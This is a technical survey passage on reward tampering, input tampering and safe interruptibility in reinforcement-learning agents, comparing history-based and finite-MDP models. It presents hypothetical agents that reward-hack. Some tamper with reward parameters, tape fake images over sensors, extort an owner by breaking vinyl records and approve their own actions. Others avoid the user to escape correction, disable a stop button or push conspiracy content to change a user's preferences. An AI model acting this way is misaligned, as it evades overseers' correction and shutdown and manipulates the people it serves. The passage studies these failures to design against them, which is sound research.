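Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, start from a general setting in which an agent holds beliefs over a countable class of environments, such as all the computable ones, and follows the policy with the highest expected utility given its history. They add a sequence of hidden states, which the agent's actions influence and its percepts only partly reveal. The model resembles a POMDP, but with countably many hidden states rather than finitely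 many.

They need the states in order to define misalignment. A designer cares about the world, so her true utility function $\dot u$ scores sequences of states, whereas the agent's utility function $\tilde u$ scores histories. The two functions take different inputs, so Everitt and Hutter first convert the designer's into a function of histories. For a complete history $h$ in the true environment $\mu$,

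$$\bar u(h) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\dot u(s_{1:\infty}) \mid h\big]$$

is the true utility that someone who knew the environment would expect after seeing $h$. The misalignment of an agent with policy $\pi$ is the average gap between the two functions, after rescaling both to mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\text{misalignment} = \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\big[\,|\tilde u(h) - \bar u(h)|\,\big].$$

They then prove that the true utility an agent can expect to produce is at least its own expected utility minus its misalignment. This holds because the average of $\bar u$ over histories equals the average of $\dot u$, and the difference between two averages cannot exceed the average absolute difference.

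For the robot with the removable cover, we can define utility as the average reward per step, without the rescaling. If the robot always covers its sensor, its own utility is 1, the true utility is 0 and the misalignment is 1, so the bound is exact. If it always works, both utilities are 0.6 and the misalignment is 0. The measure therefore depends on behaviour as well as goals, so a designer who applied it to a robot that had not yet found the cover would detect no problem.

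Everitt and Hutter use causal graphs to look for sources of misalignment. They ask whether the designer could have specified each function in the graph wrongly, whether the agent could modify it, and whether each signal could mislead or be altered by the agent. They do this for a reward program written in advance, a person who gives rewards directly, and a program that learns the reward function from data people supply along the way. In one example, a household robot receives its rewards over an encrypted channel that only its owner's fingerprint unlocks. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward falls below the maximum. In another, an AI that runs a city learns the residents' preferences through a web form, finds that it can fill in the form itself, and approves all its own actions.

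A notice on the report's front page directs readers to a 2019 paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues, which supersedes the report. They keep the causal graphs but drop the mixture over environments, and begin with MDPs that have finitely many states, actions and steps. They ask which instrumental goals an agent has, instead of measuring misalignment. An instrumental goal is something the agent can bring about that would raise its reward.

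### Reading an incentive off a graph

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means that $X$ may affect $Y$. A dotted arrow from $X$ to a decision means that the agent knows $X$ when it decides.

Two rules are enough for the results below. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence $X$ only if $X$ lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. If every path from $X$ to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions, its only possible reason to influence $X$ is to make $X$ more informative. The second rule applies to a robot that wipes its camera lens, provided that the camera is not an input to its reward program. A clean lens does not directly increase the robot's reward, but it helps the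 robot choose its next action.

The rules can rule out a motive but cannot establish one, because an arrow means only that $Y$ may depend on $X$. They can also wrongly rule out a motive if the modeller forgets an arrow. Everitt and colleagues call their results "claims" and argue for most of them from the diagrams, so the results are less formal than the theorems about CRMDPs.

### Tampering with the reward function

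An MDP with a modifiable reward function has two additional kinds of variable. $\Theta_*$ is the reward function the user intends, and $\Theta_t$ is the one that the computer actually runs at step $t$. The observed and intended rewards are

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta_*).$$

A distribution $P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t)$ describes how the running reward function changes, including through the agent's interference and the user's corrections. The modeller also lists the conditions under which the user expects the running function to come to match the intended one. Influencing the function by breaking one of these conditions counts as tampering. A standard MDP has no component for these conditions, so the MDP alone doesn't determine whether an agent's action is tampering.

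The paper's example is a grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two parameters, each $+1$ or $-1$, set the reward:

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal}).$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the program initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both parameters. If the agent steps on a parameter's tile, that parameter changes sign. The user requires the agent not to walk around her and to stay off the parameter tiles.

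The diagram for this model contains the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, so a standard agent, which maximises the reward it will observe, may have a reason to tamper. In the example, it tampers by setting both parameters to $+1$ and collects everything.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues credit the first remedy to Schmidhuber, who met the problem while designing the Gödel machine. The agent at step $k$ simulates future states and scores them with the reward function it has now, so it maximises

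$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

The 2019 paper calls this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. Everitt and Hutter had called it simulation optimisation and noted that it probably requires an agent with an explicit model of its environment. An agent that only learns the value of each action has no obvious way to separate predicting what will happen from scoring it.

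Under this rule the agent's objective changes whenever $\Theta$ does, so it may carry rocks to the goal area one day and remove them the next. This is called time inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will serve the later reward functions. It plans backwards from the last step, working out what it would do under every possible reward function before choosing the action one step earlier. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions, so it doesn't need to predict future reward functions.

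Suppose the grid holds one rock and one diamond, and the goal area has room for both. Once everything is in place, the rewards per step are as follows.

| Agent | Behaviour | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to $+1$ and brings both objects | 2 | 0 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, brings the rock | 1 | $-1$ |
| TI-ignoring | Passes the user, is corrected, brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |

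The TI-considering agent avoids the user because a corrected successor would stop collecting rocks. The path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$ in its diagram represents this motive. The TI-ignoring agent's diagram lacks this path because that agent plans as if $A_2$ would not depend on $\Theta_2$. But the TI-ignoring agent does well here only because its route leads past the user. It has no reason to seek her out, and if she stood in a far corner, it would collect the rock.

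These conclusions depend on three assumptions, each of which removes arrows from the diagram:

- The reward function is private, so it has no direct effect on the world. If other agents could read it, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise a TI-considering agent might edit it to learn something from the user's reaction.
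- The reward for a step depends on the state at that step, not on which reward function is running then.

Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. This holds even without the assumption about information, because the agent also plans as if it would never observe its later reward functions.

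Which agent is preferable depends on whether accidents or wrong goals are the greater danger. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from hackers and from its own mistakes, but it also stops its owner from correcting a faulty one. A TI-ignoring agent accepts correction, but Everitt and Hutter point out that if it builds helpers, correcting the agent doesn't correct the helpers. It also fails to anticipate being corrected. If it has worked out that people object to stealing, but its learned reward function does not yet reflect this, it steals anyway and stops only when new feedback has changed the function.

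### The match with the hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

The 2016 self-modification paper classified agents by which utility function they use to evaluate the future and which policy they expect to determine their future actions. The same two choices appear here under different names.

| Function that scores later steps | Policy expected to act later | 2016 name | 2019 name |
|---|---|---|---|
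| The one in force at each step | The present one | Hedonistic | Standard agent (a loose match) |
| The present one | The present one | Ignorant | TI-ignoring |
| The present one | The one each change would produce | Realistic | TI-considering |

Everitt and colleagues equate only the realistic and TI-considering agents. The other pairs follow from the formulas, though the match between the hedonistic and standard agents is loose. A hedonistic agent's goal changes when it edits its utility function. A standard agent's goal is always to receive reward, and only the program that issues the reward changes. The standard agent's plans are therefore consistent over time, and it makes no difference whether it expects to keep following its current policy.

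This is why a realistic agent that maximises received reward can keep its goal and still tamper. Everitt and Hutter make the same point about their "self-corruption aware" agent, which protects its reward function only if it also uses simulation optimisation.

Ignorant agents and TI-ignoring agents do not fully match, because self-modification takes no effort in the 2016 model of Everitt and colleagues, whereas in the grid the agent has to walk to a tile to change a parameter. A TI-ignoring agent won't make a detour to reach the tile, but it will step on it if the tile is on its shortest route.

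### Learning the intended function without steering it

Neither kind of current-RF agent both welcomes corrections and plans for them. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that try to do both by making the learning process uninfluenceable, meaning that the agent's actions cannot change what it expects to learn. Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics is a similar idea.

A direct learner treats $\Theta_*$ as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Under assumptions like the three above, feedback affects the intended reward only through the agent's own later decisions, so by the second graph rule the agent's only incentive regarding the feedback is to make it more informative. In the grid, the agent goes straight to the user if it knows that her update is trustworthy. The code for such an agent must account for what the agent would learn along each imagined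 future. If it instead scores those futures with the agent's current best guess of $\Theta_*$, the result is a TI-ignoring agent.

The weakness of direct learning is that the designer has to specify how feedback relates to $\Theta_*$. The agent cannot learn this relationship from experience, because it never observes the intended reward. A common assumption is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but this does not hold for feedback the agent has tampered with. The agent's motive to gather information can also be harmful, for instance if it interrogates people by force.

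The other design avoids specifying that relationship. The agent follows the reward function that the user would have installed if the agent had acted on a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It must predict what would have happened under that policy, and it may disregard a real correction that the user would not have made under it. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest making either learner TI-ignoring about changes to its own learning process, so that the user can switch the process off.

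### Why input tampering needs a POMDP

In the models above, the reward function reads the true state. A covered sensor can appear there only as a state to which the function assigns the wrong number. To describe a correct function that receives false information, the model needs an observation between the state and the reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore move to a POMDP in which

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t),$$

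where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the observation relates to the features of the state that matter for the task. Actions can change $\Theta^O_t$, and the reward depends on the observations. The agent tampers with the input if it moves $\Theta^O_t$ outside its intended range. Turning the camera is within the range, but taping a picture over the lens is not. The restriction to relevant features is necessary because a taped-over camera still shows exactly what is in front of it.

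In the new version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can tape pictures of diamonds to its lens. It gets the most reward by covering its view of all four tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. As with the delusion box, the fakes prevent the agent from seeing its real surroundings, unless the reward function uses a separate camera.

Current-RF optimisation worked because the reward function is a program that the agent can run on any imagined situation. Doing the same with $\Theta^O$ would require a program that computes what the untouched camera would have shown in any state of the world. Everitt and colleagues note that designers can rarely supply such a program and consider two other remedies.

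One option is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the grid, it could reward one step up, one step to the right and then standing still. This proves that a suitable function exists but has little practical use, since a designer who knows the policy could program it directly. It also doesn't protect against changes to the reward function, because the original function cannot penalise the agent after being replaced.

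The other remedy, based on Hibbard's model-based utility, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs. A belief state summarises past actions as well as observations, so an agent with an accurate model remembers taping a diamond to its lens and doesn't come to believe that there is a diamond in the goal area. It also gains nothing by deceiving its future self, because it chooses actions by what it now believes will happen, and it believes that self-deception would leave the diamond where it is.

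Belief-based rewards reintroduce time inconsistency because retraining can change how the predictive model represents beliefs. For example, one model might represent 90 per cent confidence in state 1 as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and a retrained model might represent it as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward function written for the first model would then encourage the opposite behaviour when used with the second. A TI-considering agent may therefore try to stop its predictive model from changing, while a TI-ignoring agent has no motive to influence it, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

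Defining reward on belief states removes the motive to tamper with the input only if the reward function interprets those states correctly. Otherwise the agent can seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. The beliefs must also represent the facts that the task depends on, and training a model to predict observations doesn't teach it to represent facts that will never affect them. The grid example meets this condition because the agent can clear its lens and look again. A belief state contains no more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based one can. The finite model therefore needs rewards defined on histories once the reward function's input can be false, as in Dewey's observation-utility agents.

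### When the reward function belongs to a person

All these models contain an intended function $\Theta_*$ that stays fixed while the agent acts, so there is always a correct answer about what the agent should have done. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), $\theta$ is the cognitive state of a person, which includes whatever affects her judgement, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model consists of states, cognitive states, actions, a reward function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state, and a transition function

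$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

through which the AI system's actions can change the person as well as the world. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal according to every reward function that the person could come to have.

In the main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob, or do nothing. Showing them puts Bob in the "influenced" state, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. Natural Bob scores the conspiracy content at $-100$ and influenced Bob scores it at $+100$. No policy satisfies both, because natural Bob wants the system never to show the content, even if he were to become a believer, while influenced Bob wants the system always to show it.

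Adding $\theta$ to the state would turn the model into an ordinary MDP only after someone had decided which reward function should score each step. Carroll and colleagues compare different ways to decide. One is the real-time objective, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which scores each step by what the person thinks at that moment. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise this, because a click expresses the user's current state. If doing nothing scores 0, showing Bob conspiracies for $H$ steps yields

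$$-100 + 100(H-1),$$

which is positive for every $H$ above 2. Over ten steps the system gains 800 by turning Bob into someone he did not want to become.

The initial-reward objective, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, scores everything by the person's judgement at the start. It fits one interpretation of reward modelling, in which developers learn a reward function from people and then train a system to maximise it. Ten steps of conspiracies now score $-1{,}000$, so the system leaves natural Bob alone. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, they score $+1{,}000$, so the system keeps him a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". In another example, a therapy chatbot learns its reward function from a patient who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging them when he might otherwise have come to question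 them.

These two objectives have the same form as the two sums that Everitt and colleagues contrasted. The real-time objective corresponds to the standard agent, and the initial-reward objective is current-RF optimisation with the reward function frozen at the first step. The standard agent is plainly flawed when $\Theta_*$ is fixed, but when $\theta$ is a person's mind, neither sum is clearly right. A TI-ignoring agent that served Bob's present wishes at every step would not try to convert him, but it would keep showing him conspiracies if something else had converted him.

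Carroll and colleagues also consider limiting influence by changing the planning horizon. Under weak conditions, maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence the person, but shortening the horizon can create other incentives for influence. With a horizon of one step, the system would leave natural Bob alone but still show conspiracies to influenced Bob, because he immediately rates them at $+100$.

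The mathematics may not be enough to determine which objective is right, because the same DR-MDP can describe very different situations. Suppose the action is exercise instead of conspiracy content, and Bob hates exercise until he starts. The numbers could be the same, but many people would now approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They find that each notion either permits undesirable influence or is so risk-averse that doing nothing is the only optimal behaviour in many settings. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when a person changes.

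## Rewriting each setting's results in the other

The theorems about universal agents and those about finite MDPs differ in both their assumptions and their formalisms. Rewriting an example from one setting in the terms of the other helps separate the effects of the assumptions from those of the formalism, because a result that still holds after the rewriting cannot be due to the formalism.

### Doubt about the cover

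In the two-state CRMDP for the removable cover, a robot that knows what the cover does and maximises observed reward covers its sensor immediately. This model has no counterpart to the threshold probability that Ring and Orseau derived for the delusion box.

Now suppose the robot is unsure whether covering the sensor works. It considers two finite MDPs, *stuck-high* and *stuck-low*. In both, the cover jams on first use, after which the sensor always reads 1 in *stuck-high* and 0 in *stuck-low*. If the robot assigns probability $P$ to *stuck-high*, covering is worth $P$ per step and working is worth 0.6. A Bayesian agent therefore covers the sensor when $P > 0.6$. Each world has only two states, so the threshold comes from the robot's uncertainty and not from the use of histories.

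Ring and Orseau's formula gives 0.71 for this robot instead of 0.6, because they assumed that leaving the box alone could yield a reward of up to 1 per step if no box existed. The two finite MDPs reproduce their figure if working yields a reward of 1 in *stuck-low*. The condition is then $P > 0.6P + (1-P)$, which requires $P > 1/1.4 \approx 0.71$.

If the robot can remove the cover, it can try it once and go back to work if the sensor reads 0. With a discount factor $\gamma$, one trial is worthwhile when

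$$P + (1-P)\,0.6\gamma > 0.6, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad P > \frac{0.6\,(1-\gamma)}{1-0.6\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ the threshold is 0.13. Below it, the robot works forever and never finds out what the cover does. AIXI can stop exploring in the same way, so this failure does not require a mixture of all computable environments either.

The robot's choice depends on $P$, which changes after the first trial, so the robot needs the history-based policy that a CRMDP allows. The reward-maximising agent of Everitt and colleagues has a belief $b(\mu)$ about each CRMDP $\mu$ in a countable class and picks the policy with the highest belief-weighted observed reward. AIXI also has memory and follows the same rule, but it considers a much larger class of possible worlds.

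### What a CRMDP leaves out

Everitt and colleagues list situations that their model does not cover. The agent might not know which state it is in, or the signal that identifies the state might be corrupt. The agent's actions might change the corruption function, for example if it builds a delusion box around itself. There might also be infinitely many states. In some of these cases the designer can repair the model by adding states.

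Extra states are enough when corruption builds up over time. Suppose that each use of the cover leaves a smear on the sensor, which raises the reading in *open* by 0.04, and that the sensor has room for ten smears. After ten uses, the robot reads 1 even while it works. The corruption in *open* depends on the past, but the designer can record the number of smears in the state. This gives 22 states, *open* and *covered* with zero to ten smears each, and the corruption function again depends only on the current state. The designer has to know in advance that smears matter, how they add up and how many the sensor can hold.

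The enlarged model is still a CRMDP, but the theorems about CRMDPs guarantee very little for it. Only one of the 22 states, *open* with no smears, is free of corruption. Even if the other assumptions behind quantilisation held, its regret bound would be 0.9995 per step, where the maximum possible regret is 1. If the smears never come off, the robot cannot return to the clean state, so the environment is no longer communicating and UCRL2's bound does not apply.

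Hidden states are harder to handle in a finite MDP. In a POMDP, the agent can compute a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state, and the belief has the Markov property. But even with two hidden states, the probability of one can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Rounding probabilities to the nearest hundredth gives 101 belief states for two hidden states and about four trillion for ten, and the rounded process is only approximately Markov. To compute beliefs, the agent also needs the probability of each percept in each hidden state. The designer must therefore specify how the sensors fail, but she does not know this in a corruption problem.

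If the state signal is corrupt, the designer can replace each state with a pair consisting of the actual state and the displayed one, which turns $n$ states into $n^2$ pairs. This makes the model correct, but the agent sees only the displayed state, so it faces a POMDP. The majority vote from the decoupled-feedback theorem can then fail. Normally, when at most one state is corrupt, reports from three different states are enough to establish a true reward. But a robot whose location display is broken in the shower may believe that it has visited the kitchen, the hall and the study, and count one false report three times. To restore the theorem, the designer needs some states where she can guarantee both the location signal and the reward.

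When an environment has infinitely many states, no finite model of it is exact, but a discounting agent may not need an exact one. In an earlier example, the agent received a reward whenever it had pressed a left and a right button equally often, which requires an unlimited counter. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ that treats every imbalance above 44 as impossible to correct loses at most about 1 per cent of the maximum value, because restoring the balance would take at least 45 steps. Its model needs only 90 states, but the designer still has to know to track the imbalance.

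### What a history-based model leaves out

Translating a CRMDP into a history-based environment is easy. The percept consists of the state and the observed reward, and the rule is

$$\nu(s_t\,\hat r_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \begin{cases} T(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t) & \text{if } \hat r_t = \hat R(s_t), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This rule describes everything the agent can see but doesn't include the true reward $\dot R$, so many CRMDPs become the same history-based environment. For example, if rewards can take the 11 values $0, 0.1, \ldots, 1$, a two-state CRMDP has $11^2 = 121$ possible true reward functions, and each is compatible with the same observed rewards under a suitable corruption function. The no-free-lunch theorem relies on two such CRMDPs, a world and its mirror image.

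*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) starts from AIXI's formula, which adds up only the rewards that a program prints as part of the percepts. The formula treats all 121 cases as a single environment. The amount of true reward AIXI loses is therefore undefined until someone adds a true utility function, as Everitt and Hutter did in 2018 by introducing hidden states.

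Once a true reward exists, the mirror-image argument also applies to AIXI, with $\dot r(h)$ and $1 - \dot r(h)$ as the two possible true rewards after history $h$. Unlimited computing power does not help AIXI determine which is correct, because its percepts do not contain that information.

AIXI's preference for simple explanations does not reliably fill the gap. Suppose that every program in the mixture also prints a true reward that the agent never sees, and that the agent maximises the expected value of this hidden number. One program sets the true reward equal to the observed reward. Another does the same but prints 0 while the sensor is covered, and is ten bits longer. The first starts with about a thousand times the weight of the second, and no percept can change this ratio, so the agent's choice depends on the prior. If these are the only two candidates, the agent expects a true reward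 of about 0.999 from covering the sensor, so it covers the sensor. With a different universal computer, the second program might be shorter, and the agent would work instead.

The positive CRMDP theorems assume at most $q$ corrupt states, but this limit does not carry over to the history-based setting. The robot has $2^t$ possible action sequences of length $t$, and half of them end with *cover*, so if each history is a state, a single faulty sensor produces infinitely many corrupt states. A history-based theorem has to limit corruption in some other way, such as by description length, as Ebtekar and Cohen do.

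### Compressing histories into states

A history-based problem can sometimes be turned into a finite MDP by grouping histories. A map $\phi$ assigns each history to one of finitely many states. The probability of the next state $s'$ and reward $r'$ after history $h$ and action $a$ is then a sum over all the observations that lead to $s'$:

$$\nu_\phi(s'r' \mid h a) = \sum_{o'\,:\,\phi(h a o' r') = s'} \nu(o'r' \mid h a).$$

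If this probability is the same for all histories in a group, the grouped process is an MDP. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) shows that the MDP's optimal policy is then optimal for the original problem. For a robot whose cover jams on first use, two groups are enough: histories that contain *cover* and histories that do not. Other problems that reduce this way include chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy and, approximately, classical physics, where the last two observations determine what happens next.

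Hutter's main result drops the requirement that the grouped process be an MDP. Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the discounted reward that the agent can expect after history $h$ if it takes action $a$ and then acts optimally. Suppose that, for every action, histories in the same group have values of $Q^*$ within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Now build a finite MDP by averaging the probabilities $\nu_\phi$ over the histories in each group, with any weights. Its optimal policy loses at most

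$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in the original problem.

The proof first bounds $\delta$, the largest difference between $Q^*$ in the original problem and the corresponding value in the finite MDP. Looking one step ahead multiplies the error in later values by $\gamma$, and averaging over a group adds at most $\varepsilon$, so $\delta \le \gamma\delta + \varepsilon$, which gives $\delta \le \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that relies on the finite MDP's values may overrate one action and underrate another, each by up to this amount, so it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ per choice. Summing the discounted losses over all choices gives the bound.

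Grouping histories by their rounded $Q^*$ values satisfies the condition in any environment. If $\varepsilon'$ is the loss that the designer will accept and $|A|$ is the number of actions, the number of states is at most

$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|A|}.$$

With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a permitted loss of 10 per cent of the maximum value, this comes to nine million states, however complicated the environment is. Hutter acknowledges the objection that anyone who knew $Q^*$ would already know how to act. He argues that the result still helps a learner that searches through candidate maps, because the learner can accept a map without checking the Markov property.

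The condition on $Q^*$ matters because it is not enough for the same action to be best throughout a group. In Hutter's counterexample, action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, while $\beta$ gives 0 in state 0 and 1/2 in state 1. An agent that maximizes only the next reward should always choose $\alpha$. But $\alpha$ always leads to state 0, while $\beta$ leads to each state half the time. Merging the two states therefore makes $\alpha$ appear to give 1/6 on average and $\beta$ 1/4, so the agent picks $\beta$.

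### Merging a deluded state with an honest one

These results concern received reward, and a map that preserves it can erase the difference between real work and delusion. For example, whether the robot with the removable cover is in *open* or *covered*, working next gives a reward of 0.6 and covering next gives a reward of 1. Every history therefore has the same $Q^*$ values, and the map merges *open* and *covered* into one state. The compressed model still gives the correct policy for maximising observed reward, which is to always cover the sensor.

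Here the designer could still attach the true rewards to the actions, with 0.6 for *work* and 0 for *cover*. In other cases this is impossible. Suppose that a robot's first action is either to repair its gripper or to tape a picture of a perfect gauge reading over its sensor. Sorting boxes and carrying boxes then both earn an observed reward of 1, but their true reward is 1 after the repair and 0 after the taping. All histories after the first action can be mapped to one state, in which every action earns an observed reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. Any function of this state and the action gives an action the same value in both cases, so it is wrong about the true reward by at least 1/2 in one of them.

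The merged process in this example is an exact MDP, so the problem does not come from dropping the Markov property. Even if the robot's other camera showed the tape clearly, it would make no difference, because the formula for $\nu_\phi$ sums over all observations that lead to the same state.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues use a practical version of this kind of compression. Their agent describes a history by a list of true-or-false features, which the designer can write in a formal logic. An earlier method scored a set of features by how many bits it took to encode the sequence of states, the rewards given the states and actions, and the map itself. Yang-Zhao and colleagues drop the term for the state sequence to concentrate on predicting reward.

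The feature-selection method tests, for each reward value, whether a given state and action make that value more than $D$ times as likely as all other reward values together. It removes any feature that never changes the result of this test, repeats the process on random subsets of the features, and keeps the features that survive often enough. The resulting agent controlled epidemics on large contact networks.

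A robot using this procedure might have two features, "the camera shows a 1" and "there is a picture taped over the lens". The first predicts the reward perfectly, since the reward is whatever number the camera shows. The second doesn't improve the prediction, so the procedure can discard it, even though it is the only feature that distinguishes a deluded history from an honest one. Restoring the dropped term would not help, because an extra feature makes the sequence of states longer to encode. A designer could require the procedure to keep the second feature, but only if she had thought of the tape beforehand.

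A compression that preserves the designer's intent exists if the history determines the true reward. Hutter's theorem holds for any reward between 0 and 1, so it applies to true reward as well as received reward, with the same limit of nine million states. But the agent cannot find this compression from experience, because it has no true rewards to test its predictions against.

### Goals that no state-based reward expresses

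A CRMDP represents the designer's intent as a reward function on states. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks in finite environments cannot be expressed this way, even if the reward may also depend on the action and the next state. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of finite sequences of states and actions. For each, they find an environment and a task that no such reward function captures.

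One of their examples requires the agent to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. A version for the robot has a day shift and a night shift, which alternate whatever the robot does. The designer wants it to cover its sensor for cleaning in one of the two shifts and to work in the other, and does not mind which. Since the robot's actions do not affect the shifts, the value of a policy is a sum $f + g$ of what it earns by day and by night. Write $c$ for *cover* and $w$ for *work*. Then

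$$\underbrace{[f(c) + g(w)] + [f(w) + g(c)]}_{\text{acceptable policies}} = \underbrace{[f(c) + g(c)] + [f(w) + g(w)]}_{\text{unacceptable policies}}.$$

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no reward function can express the task. The same problem arises in a grid where the agent may move in any direction but must never change direction. A reward that makes all four straight-line policies optimal also makes mixtures of them optimal.

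Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm lists the policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, then uses linear programming to look for rewards that make all of them worse than the acceptable ones. In tests on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, some sets were inexpressible under nearly all conditions. Sets of very different policies were harder to express than sets of similar ones. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a later paper on the same question, derives exact conditions for three other ways of ranking policies.

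A designer can get around these limits by adding memory to the state. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out, the counterexamples concern rewards that are Markov in the environment's own state space. If the robot's state also records what it did in the last shift, the designer can express the cleaning task with a reward of 1 for doing something different each time. A state can therefore contain enough to predict the world but too little to define the reward the designer wants. A utility function over histories avoids this limitation because it can refer to any earlier action.

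The designer also needs to know which environment the agent will face. Abel and colleagues show that some tasks can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments with the same states and actions, but not by a single reward function that works in all of them. This matters for agents such as AIXI, which are meant to act well in an unknown environment.

### Safe interruption in both settings

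Some results transfer between the settings without rewriting. A guarantee that covers every computable history-based environment also covers every computable finite MDP. Counterexamples transfer in the opposite direction, so a claim that fails in one two-state MDP cannot hold for all history-based environments.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) work in both settings in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They assume that the reward function is correct and that a human operator sometimes has to stop the agent. In their example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it may learn to stay indoors. Another agent might learn to disable the button that stops it.

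They define an interruption as a temporary change of policy. A function $I(h_{<t})$ gives the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ limits how reliably the agent obeys. If the agent's own policy is $\pi$ and the interruption policy is $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, the agent acts according to

$$\theta_t I(h_{<t})\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a_t \mid h_{<t}) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h_{<t})\big)\,\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}).$$

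The limit $\theta_t$ must approach 1, so that the agent eventually almost always obeys interruptions. The agent is safely interruptible if $\pi$ is still asymptotically optimal for a future without interruptions. It then plans like the ignorant agent in the self-modification model.

An agent that instead plans for interruptions can fail this test in a two-state MDP with $\gamma = 0.5$. Action $a$ pays 1 in both states and takes the agent from the first state to the second, so always choosing $a$ is worth 2 without interruptions. In the first state, action $b$ pays 0.9 and keeps the agent there, so always choosing $b$ is worth 1.8. In the second state, an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which pays 0 there. If this happens at least half the time, always choosing $a$ is worth less than 1.75. The agent therefore stays in the first state forever, where nobody can interrupt it. Because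 the definition covers all history-based agents, this MDP is also a counterexample in the general setting.

For learning agents, the proof in finite MDPs depends on how the algorithm updates its estimates. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best action will follow, whatever the agent does next. Forced actions therefore do not bias its estimates, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in communicating finite MDPs if it keeps exploring. Sarsa uses the action that follows, so its estimates include the effect of interruptions, but a simple modification makes it safely interruptible too. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies the same problem for several agents learning at once.

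The agent has to ignore some interruptions in order to explore. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions sets $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to the current state and $c'$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c' = 1$, the agent still ignores 1 per cent of interruptions after 10,000 visits. Another schedule, $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, does not require counting visits, but with $c' = 1$ the agent still ignores about 5 per cent of interruptions after a billion steps. A smaller $c'$ makes the agent obey more interruptions but explore more slowly.

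In the general setting, Orseau and Armstrong show that even an incomputable agent that learns to act optimally in all deterministic computable environments can be made safely interruptible. Safe interruptibility therefore does not require finitely many states, although this result assumes a deterministic environment, unlike the result for Q-learning.

Safe interruptibility does not prevent wireheading in either setting, since both proofs use the reward the agent receives. If an operator keeps removing the cover from the robot's sensor, a Q-learning robot will not learn to avoid her. But it will still learn that covering the sensor gives a reward of 1, and it will cover the sensor again whenever it is free to choose.

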